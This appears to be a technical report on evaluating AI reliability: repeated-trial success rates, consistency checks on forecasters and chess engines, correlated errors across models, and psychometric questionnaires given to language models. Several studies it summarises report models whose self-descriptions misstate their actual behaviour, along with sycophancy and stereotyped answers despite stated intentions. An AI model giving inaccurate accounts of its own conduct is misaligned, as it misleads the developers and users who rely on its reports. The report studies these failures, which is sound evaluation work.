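Suppose the assistant mishandles one refund dispute in ten and never fails otherwise. In November, when disputes make up 1% of conversations, it fails on average once in 1,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations with this mix has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and that result would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. In January, disputes rise to 10% of conversations and the failure rate rises to 1%, more than three times the limit that was correct for November. Setting a limit that stays correct is harder for the developer of a general-purpose agent, because users keep finding new things to ask of it.

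### Success in every attempt

Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single attempt. A stricter measure, passᵏ, is the share that it completes in every one of k attempts. If the attempts were independent and every task equally hard, the pᵏ formula would give this share.

Real results can differ greatly from the formula's predictions. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results from the 2024 benchmark τ-bench, on which GPT-4o, an older model, completed 61% of retail tasks in one attempt and 25% in all of eight. The formula would predict only 2% for eight. Differences in difficulty between tasks can explain the gap. An agent that always completes a quarter of the tasks, and has a 48% chance on each of the others, would also score 61% on single attempts and 25% on eight. Evaluators therefore have to measure passᵏ by repeating the tasks,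 because they cannot calculate it from the average success rate.

Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, with two harnesses and three attempts per task. With the simpler harness, average pass@1 was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. The decline depended on the kind of work. Partial-credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for processing documents.

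Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster on long tasks than independent errors would predict, but their evidence is weak. They treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as four short tasks, so a model that completes 75.8% of short tasks should complete 33% of the longer ones. Their example, Qwen3 30B, completed only 22.2%. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. They also attribute the faster decline to errors that lead to more errors. That cannot be the reason, because such clustering makes a run with no errors more likely.

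Three attempts also provide little evidence of reliability on any single task. If an agent succeeds all three times, the exact 95% upper limit on its failure probability is still 63%. To show with the same confidence that its assistant completes a particular task at least 99% of the time, the retailer would need 299 successes in a row.

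## Checking whether a system contradicts itself

To estimate reliability from failures, somebody has to recognise a failure, and for that they usually need to know the right answer. Often nobody does, for example when a system forecasts next year's elections. Internal consistency analysis gets around this by looking for disagreement. Engineers can compare a system's specification, code, logs and stored data with one another, or they can compare its answers to related questions. (Agreement among the items of a test, which statistics such as Cronbach's alpha measure, is evidence about the test rather than the system.)

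### Agreement among a system's records

An invariant is a condition that should hold in every state of a system. For the retailer's assistant, one invariant is that the refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid. A program can check this after every refund without information about whether any particular refund was justified. If an order for 40 dollars has refunds of 25 and 20 dollars, either a refund or the record of the payment is wrong.

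Reconciliation compares two records of the same events. For example, an assistant's log lists the refunds it granted, and the bank statement lists the refunds that left the account. A refund that appears on only one list shows that something went wrong, but not which record is incorrect. The comparison is much less useful if one record is derived from the other. If a nightly program rebuilds the log from the bank's data, a refund that the assistant promised but the bank never received will be missing from both.

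Requirements can also contradict one another before anyone has written any code. A set of requirements is satisfiable if some behaviour would meet all of them. Suppose the retailer requires the assistant to delete everything about a customer within a day of being asked, and to keep a record of every refund for six years. Engineers can write these rules as logical formulas and give them to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a case in which all the formulas are true. They also have to specify the situation they want to check, in which a customer who has had a refund asks for deletion. Otherwise the solver will find a case where the rules don't clash, such as a customer with no refunds, and report no conflict.

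A specification can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose it says that refunds go to the account holder, when they should go to whoever paid, and someone else paid for the order as a gift. The requirements can all be met at once, the code follows them, and the log matches the bank statement. Every check passes because every record contains the same mistake. Verification establishes only that the code agrees with the specification, so finding this mistake requires validation against outside information, such as a complaint from the person who paid for the gift.

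The same limit applies when language models write the documents. *Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents that turn a list of requirements into design diagrams and documentation. Requirements can get lost or change meaning as they pass between agents, and separate diagrams may conflict over what a component does, so one agent checks the others' work for consistency. The six practitioners interviewed for the paper found the results useful as first drafts but stressed that people must still validate the requirements and approve the design.

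### Why a contradiction proves an error

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. If the true probability of the event is p, the two errors add up to

|0.7 − p| + |0.5 − (1 − p)| = |0.7 − p| + |p − 0.5| ≥ 0.2.

The inequality holds because 0.7 and 0.5 are 0.2 apart, so the distances from p to each of them must add up to at least 0.2. At least one forecast is therefore wrong by 0.1 or more, though the check doesn't show which.

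The contradiction is a fault even for people who doubt that a one-off event has a true probability, because a consistent pair of forecasts would score better whether or not the event happens. A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Forecasts of 0.7 that the event will happen and 0.5 that it won't score a total of 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 if it happens and 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 if it doesn't. The consistent pair 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72.

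Passing the check proves very little. A forecaster that always gives 0.5 passes, even though it has no information about any event. A forecaster also passes if it gives 0.95 for an event and 0.05 for its negation when the event's true probability is 0.05. Its two errors total 1.8, nine times the minimum for the forecaster that contradicted itself.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method for testing models whose answers people cannot grade. The tester looks for inputs whose relationship constrains what the correct answers can be. If the model's answers violate that constraint, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a team's chance of winning the World Cup cannot exceed its chance of surviving the group stage.

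Fluri and colleagues describe their method as a form of metamorphic testing, which software engineers have used since the 1990s. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° can still check that a program returns the same value for 37° and 143°, because the two sines are equal. Passing this check doesn't show that the values are correct, because a program that returns zero for every angle would also pass.

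### Chess, forecasts and bail

Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human, so people are poor judges of its evaluation of a position. But even a beginner can see that rotating the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations before and after. The evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and they changed by more than 0.5 for about 180 positions (0.09%). A search designed to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did.

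Another test exposed a blunder in a position from a master-level game. Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

Fluri and colleagues tested the forecasts of two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. They also tried telling the models to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The table shows how often each model strongly contradicted itself.

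| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Sports records and running totals change in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

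The instruction helped with negation but not with the other checks. The apparent increases are small enough to be chance, since there were only 104 reworded questions and 51 tests of Bayes' rule, but they give no sign that GPT-4 had acquired a more consistent picture of the world.

The third task was to decide whether criminal suspects should get bail. Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 real records and made some of them worse, for instance by adding earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse version. This rate is much lower than in forecasting, but it does not show that the model is a better judge than forecaster. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model could easily follow a simple rule because each record had only a few features, and such a rule can be applied consistently even if it is unjust.

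The proof of error also depends on whether the questions are related in the way the tester believes. If a rewording subtly changes a question's meaning, two different answers may both be right. Fluri and colleagues checked their rewordings by hand but accept that they may have missed some faulty ones.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Consistency checks cannot prove that a system is accurate, but they might still predict its accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this by applying ten logical checks to forecasters built on eight language models. The test used questions whose outcomes were already known but came after the models' training data ended.

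To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues asked how much money a trader could make from each contradiction. Suppose a forecaster has to buy tickets at its own prices, and pays 70 cents for one that is worth a dollar if an event happens and 50 cents for one that is worth a dollar if it doesn't. The pair costs $1.20 and always pays $1, so the forecaster loses 20 cents to the trader who sold it. Paleka and colleagues use market rules under which prices move as people trade, which reduces the trader's guaranteed profit in this example to about 4 cents. They count a profit of 1 cent or more as a failed check.

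The table shows the correlation between this measure of a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. A high correlation means that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

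The conditional probability check was the best indicator of accuracy, possibly because it is harder to pass without knowledge. A forecaster that always gives 0.5 fails it, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The negation check was useless on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they arise partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The combined checks were only slightly more informative than error rates on a general knowledge test, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores.

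The correlation also doesn't mean that removing contradictions makes a forecaster accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its forecasts to fit together. It contradicted itself less on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The Brier score calculation above helps to explain why. Moving from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 improves the total for the pair, but if the event happens, the forecast of 0.6 is worse than the original 0.7. A consistency score is therefore more informative about a system that hasn't been tuned to pass the checks.

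### Wrong answers that never vary

Developers often ask a language model the same question several times and trust the answer more if it stays the same. This method detects errors that vary between attempts. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that stay the same, which they call self-consistent errors. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 15 further attempts gave an answer with the same meaning.

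Nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, answered science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but their self-consistent errors were about as common as those of smaller models, or slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

Tan and colleagues then tested four types of error detector. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. Each figure is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

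| What the detector uses | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| The probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The third detector fails almost by definition, because self-consistent errors are the ones on which repeated answers agree. The other three results are more informative, because those detectors don't rely on repetition and still did worse on self-consistent errors. A classifier that also used the internal activity of a second model raised the last figure from 0.79 to 0.87.

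*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model that repeats the same answer to a hard question is likely to be correct. The study collected 265,000 answers, 50 for each combination of question and set-up. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but about equally accurate. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons of model, prompt and subject, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, so the 48% figure may not apply to newer ones.

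### When agreement is evidence of truth

In other circumstances, agreement is excellent evidence. Suppose five advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If four of the advisers simply copy the fifth, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

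The gap is wider when all five advisers say yes. If the odds that yes is correct start out even, each independent yes multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, because an adviser is 7/3 times as likely to say yes when yes is correct as when it is wrong. Five independent yeses raise the odds to about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. A copied yes leaves the odds unchanged, because the copier repeats it whether or not it is correct.

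If an adviser answers by tossing a coin, their agreement also leaves the odds unchanged, even though the toss is independent. Agreement is therefore evidence only if the sources are at least partly independent and each is at least somewhat reliable.

Philosophers reached the same conclusion when debating whether beliefs can be justified by fitting together. C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable, provided each has some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that no initial credibility is needed. Olsson proved Lewis right in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) for witnesses whose reports depend only on the facts they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* outlines the proof and notes that some philosophers reject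 its definitions of independence or credibility.

### Does more coherence mean more truth?

Coherence is more than the absence of contradiction. *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* gives the example of three statements: this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, and today is Thursday. They are consistent, but they don't support one another as the parts of a good explanation do.

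Klein and Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. In their example, a detective has strong evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the belief in the twin makes the set more coherent, but less likely to be entirely true, because the set now includes another claim that could be false.

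Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepted the proof but judged the beliefs individually rather than as a set. This seems reasonable, since discovering the twin makes it more likely that Dunnit is guilty. Olsson objects that Klein and Warfield consider the bare statements, when they should consider how probable the statements are once someone believes or reports them.

Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005), in *Against Coherence*, showed that the problem remains even after allowing for this. Invented numbers can illustrate the argument by Bovens and Hartmann. Take two sets of three statements. Before any witness speaks, each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true, but the sets differ in how they are likely to be false. Independent witnesses then report all three statements, and each witness is r times as likely to make a statement if it is true as if it is false.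 If aₖ is the initial probability that exactly k of the statements are false, the probability that all three are true becomes

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/r + a₂/r² + a₃/r³).

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true after the reports, r = 10 | All true after the reports, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 0% | 65% | 62% | 18% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

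Set B is more likely to be true than set A if the witnesses are good, and less likely if they are poor. A measure of coherence depends only on the statements, so it ranks the two sets the same way in both cases and must be wrong in at least one. A consistency score for an AI system has a similar weakness, because evaluators calculate it from the answers alone, without knowing how reliable the system is.

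### How independent AI models are

Developers often ask several models to get independent opinions, but the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

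In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but it was impossible to tell which one from the vote.

Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. This appears to contradict the 60% and 87% figures, but those cover only cases where the models were wrong, whereas the denominator of the 9.6% also includes questions that Llama answered correctly. A second model can catch many errors by being right more often, even if the two models' errors tend to coincide.

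Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of items, when independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

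An average correlation between pairs of models can also hide how often all the models fail together. For example, three models might each be wrong half the time, with all three wrong on a quarter of questions and exactly one wrong on the rest, each model equally often. The errors of any two models are then uncorrelated. If every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right, the errors of any two models would still be uncorrelated, but the three would never all be wrong on the same question.

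*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and directly measures how often models all fail together. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method that chooses among the models' answers could have solved those problems. With only 17 such problems, a few mistakes in the answer key would noticeably change the rate.

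Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the shared rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They then both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this shared rate only to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate without changing the correlation lowers it to 4.2%. When Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The shared rates were 8.9% and 9.8%,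 respectively. With another way of reading the verdicts, the shared rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

Gorbett and colleagues also use contradictions to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They show two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the method can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth. In tests on three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, and contradictions could prove only 2% to 11%.

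To test its claim that the assistant's answers about stored facts agree across different wordings, the retailer should ask each question in a new conversation, so that the assistant cannot repeat an earlier answer. A disagreement proves that at least one answer is wrong, and a long series of matching answers supports the claim. But matching answers cannot show that a stored delivery address is right, because they all draw on the same note. A record of a parcel that the customer signed for at that address would be independent evidence.

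## What agreement among test items shows

Psychologists say a test has internal consistency when scores on its items (the individual questions or tasks) rise and fall together across everyone who takes it. This differs from consistency among one system's answers, where a contradiction is evidence about that system. Suppose a retailer tries out 20 assistants on 50 customer requests. If the assistants that handle one request well tend to handle the others well too, the total score probably separates assistants that are better at something from those that are worse at it, but the agreement doesn't show what that something is.

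Agreement among items is one sign of a test's reliability, the degree to which its scores are stable and repeatable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) expresses reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, like the coefficient that Hardy and colleagues used for agent rankings. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) lists two further signs: scores stay the same when the test is repeated, and when the questions are reworded without changing their meaning. Language models can do badly on the last of these, and Lin cites experiments in which changing only the prompt's format moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

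### Cronbach's alpha

The usual measure of agreement among items is Cronbach's alpha. For a test with k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If they move together, the total varies more than that, and alpha rises towards 1. When all the items have the same variance, the formula simplifies to

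α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where r is the mean correlation between pairs of items. Take items that are only weakly related, with r = 0.2. Ten of them give an alpha of 2 / 2.8 = 0.71, which just passes the conventional threshold of 0.7. A hundred of them give 20 / 20.8 = 0.96, which most researchers would call excellent, although the items are no more closely related than before.

Random errors partly cancel out in a longer test, so its higher alpha reflects a total score that really is more repeatable. But a high alpha doesn't show that the items measure a single quality. Suppose 50 items test arithmetic and 50 test spelling, with a correlation of 0.4 between items of the same kind and none between arithmetic and spelling. The mean correlation is about 0.2, so alpha is 0.96, even though the test measures two unrelated skills.

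Alpha is most useful when it is low. If two measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, random error limits the correlation we can expect between them to √(R₁ × R₂). A test with a reliability of 0.5 can therefore be expected to correlate at most 0.71 with even a perfectly measured outcome. A test with a reliability of 0.96 has a ceiling of 0.98, but its actual correlation with the outcome could still be zero. Validity is whether the scores mean what someone says they mean, and Lin stresses that it depends on who takes the test. Researchers who have validated a questionnaire for people need new evidence before they interpret a language model's answers to it.

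### Response bias that looks like a trait

Many researchers have given language models personality questionnaires and taken a high alpha as a sign that the models have stable traits. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested another explanation in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Some models may tend to pick high numbers and others low ones, whatever the question. This response bias would also make answers to different questions rise and fall together.

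Reverse-worded items can separate a bias from a trait. On a scale of neuroticism, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. Meyer and colleagues write the answer of model i to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the model's trait, bᵢ is its bias and εᵢⱼ is random noise. The sign kⱼ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one, so the trait pushes the two kinds of answer in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction. Half the difference between the forward and reversed answers, added to m, estimates the trait. Their average minus m estimates the bias. Two invented models on a scale from 1 to 5 show how this works:

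| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious model | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Model that favours high numbers | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

A questionnaire with only forward items could not tell these models apart.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models, 46 open and 10 proprietary, 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five instruments came from a 300-item personality questionnaire, for which they had answers from 20,993 people, and 24 came from a study of risk-taking with 1,507 people. Some of the risk instruments were choices between gambles. A model with a taste for risk should pick the riskier gamble, whether it is option A or option B, while a biased model may pick B every time.

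On the personality questionnaire, people who scored high on forward items tended to give low answers to reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, which is 81 to 90% between models and 9 to 16% between people. These figures describe differences between models, not the effect of bias on a typical answer. If developers had trained all 56 models to have the same temperament, even a small bias would explain most of the remaining differences.

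The models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with no reversed items, or almost none. On balanced instruments, which have about as many reversed items as forward ones, alpha fell to around zero or below, and to −0.52 on one of the behavioural tasks. Alpha falls because researchers flip the reversed answers before calculating it, so that a 5 becomes a 1. A bias towards high numbers then raises the scores on forward items and lowers them on reversed items, and the correlations cancel out. People's answers to balanced instruments still agreed well.

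Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern with all ten question formats they tried. Trouble with negation does not explain it, since the correlations on the personality questionnaire hardly changed when they left out reversed items containing a negation. The bias was weaker in the proprietary models but still present. Its size in current leading models is uncertain, because the study tested only ten proprietary models, all from spring 2026 or earlier.

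Contreras (2026) partly replicated this result with a shorter personality questionnaire in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. For extraversion, alpha was 0.93 on the forward items alone and 0.17 on the full scale. But the full scales for the other four traits had alphas between 0.63 and 0.80, so agreement does not always collapse when a scale includes reversed items. Leading models made up a larger share of Contreras's sample, which may be part of the reason.

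### Consistent self-descriptions and actual behaviour

Items written for people, such as "I like to go to parties", may also suit language models badly. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as adding unrequested background or declining ambiguous requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers to 240 of the items, which asked for a rating from 1 to 5, fell into five groups, or factors. Contreras kept the 100 items that fitted these factors most clearly.

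All five factors had alphas of at least 0.93. These high alphas were not mainly due to the number of items, because even the ten items on boldness had an alpha of 0.93, which implies a mean correlation of about 0.57 between items. A bias towards one end of the scale also cannot easily explain all five, since 11 of the 29 items on responsiveness, for example, ran in the opposite direction to the rest. Contreras raised the alphas by selecting items that correlated with each other. Alpha was almost the same in the half of the answers not used for the selection, but those answers came from the same 25 models.

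To check whether the self-descriptions were accurate, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Alpha | Self-description and people's ratings | Self-description and AI judges' ratings | People's and AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
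| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (is cautious, refuses) | 0.94 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (is original, has opinions) | 0.93 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

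The models' self-descriptions were almost uncorrelated with people's ratings of their behaviour, with a mean correlation of 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings cannot explain this result for guardedness, because the ratings' reliability of 0.62 allowed a correlation of up to 0.78. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

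Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation was 0.40, which is 71% of the 0.56 maximum expected given the noise in people's ratings. But with 25 models, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that described themselves as verbose also wrote hardly more words (a correlation of 0.12), so if the link is real, it probably concerns unrequested extras rather than length.

On responsiveness, the self-descriptions matched the AI judges' ratings (0.53) better than people's (0.18). Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain this. Contreras suggests that the judges and the tested models may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If so, a developer who checked self-descriptions only against AI judges would find support that people's ratings do not provide. However, the evidence for the difference is weak, since it had a p-value of 0.042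 in a single test and would not remain significant after correcting for the five factors.

The main result also depends on the 20 requests, which may have given the models too few chances to show some of these tendencies. On the four requests designed to bring out guardedness, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.35, compared with −0.14 across all 20. The interval still included zero, but a larger set of such requests might show a link that did not appear in the full set.

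### The case for questionnaires

Some researchers find questionnaires informative for language models. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models with the 300-item questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues used and a shorter one. They asked each model to answer as various characters, described in a few lines about their hobbies, families or favourite food. Combining 50 descriptions with different instructions and answer formats produced 1,250 sets of answers per model.

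In larger models trained to follow instructions, alpha was often above 0.9, and scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of up to 0.90. When Serapio-García and colleagues told models to be, for example, extremely talkative, the models' scores and the social media posts they wrote changed as intended.

A bias towards high or low numbers cannot explain these alphas, because 40 to 60% of the items for each trait are reversed. But the 1,250 "respondents" were all the same model with different prompts. The study is good evidence that a capable model can portray a character consistently across hundreds of questions. It does not show how one model's usual behaviour differs from another's, which Meyer and colleagues examined. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports noteworthy personality differences between models, but also that a single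 model's traits can change with the topic and the system instructions.

Role-play can also be consistent without being realistic. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), Garzón, Baron and colleagues had a model answer questions about retirement as particular survey respondents. Given only facts such as their age, income and education, the model produced answers that were internally consistent but too much alike. The answers reproduced the finding that attitude to risk, focus on the future and financial knowledge each predict saving, but not how these three factors interact. Only simulated respondents based on a fuller set of survey answers reproduced the interactions.

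Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) make a stronger argument for self-reports in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They point out that broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, so they asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they were going to test, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was 0.40 for risk-taking, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), about as high as in studies of people. Broad personality traits did not predict the models' behaviour.

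Much of this success disappeared when the task came in a new conversation, as it normally would in real use. The correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Models described their sycophancy fairly consistently in both settings but behaved differently, which suggests that the questions had influenced their behaviour. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

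In a fourth task, on stereotypes, the more firmly a model stated that it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. The correlation was similar in the same conversation (−0.59) and in a new one (−0.66). Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with theory, because people sometimes show the same pattern. Even so, a developer who took the stated intention at face value would wrongly expect a firmer intention to mean less stereotyped answers.

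The retailer could ask its assistant whether it checks an order before promising a refund, but the retailer would have to compare the answers with refund records from separate conversations before relying on them.

### Finding faulty items

Agreement among items is more directly useful for finding mistakes in a test. If systems that do well on the rest of a benchmark tend to fail a question that weaker systems get right, the question may be faulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to nine benchmarks in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. For each benchmark, they calculated how strongly every question correlated with the others and gave the 50 most suspicious questions to reviewers, mostly subject experts. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 had a real flaw.

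On a question about a total price in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a safety benchmark, one request used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that took the word literally and wrote about birds got better scores. Such flaws can matter a great deal when the best systems have nearly perfect scores. Truong and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after other researchers corrected the benchmark.

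About 30% of the first 100 questions of GSM8K were flawed, nearly all because of the grader, so checking questions at random would also have found many problems. The 84% therefore does not show how much better the method is than random checking. The method also needs results from many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

A low correlation is a reason to inspect a question, not to delete it, because the question may be the only one that tests a particular skill. Removing it would raise alpha but make the test narrower. Correlations also can't reveal some flaws. If the answer key is wrong and every model therefore fails the question, its scores don't vary, so its correlation with other questions can't be calculated.

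## How to compare systems fairly on standardised tasks

The retailer's fourth claim is that its assistant completes more tasks than the same model without memory. To test this claim, the retailer has to make sure that only the memory could have produced the difference.

NIST's AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices, divides automated benchmark evaluation into three stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it in January 2026 as an initial public draft, open for comments until 31 March. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, excluded agents from its own guidance and referred evaluators to AI 800-2, among other documents, for the extra problems they raise.

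### Tasks, scoring and baselines

Evaluators should choose the tasks before they know how either system does on them, or they may pick tasks that favour one system. They also need to check the scoring. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, reports 9,660 runs of coding agents that tried to fix bugs in public software projects. Before any agent ran on the main pool of tasks, Nguyen graded each task twice, once with a known correct fix and once with no fix. One of the 580 tasks passed with no fix, so Nguyen removed it.

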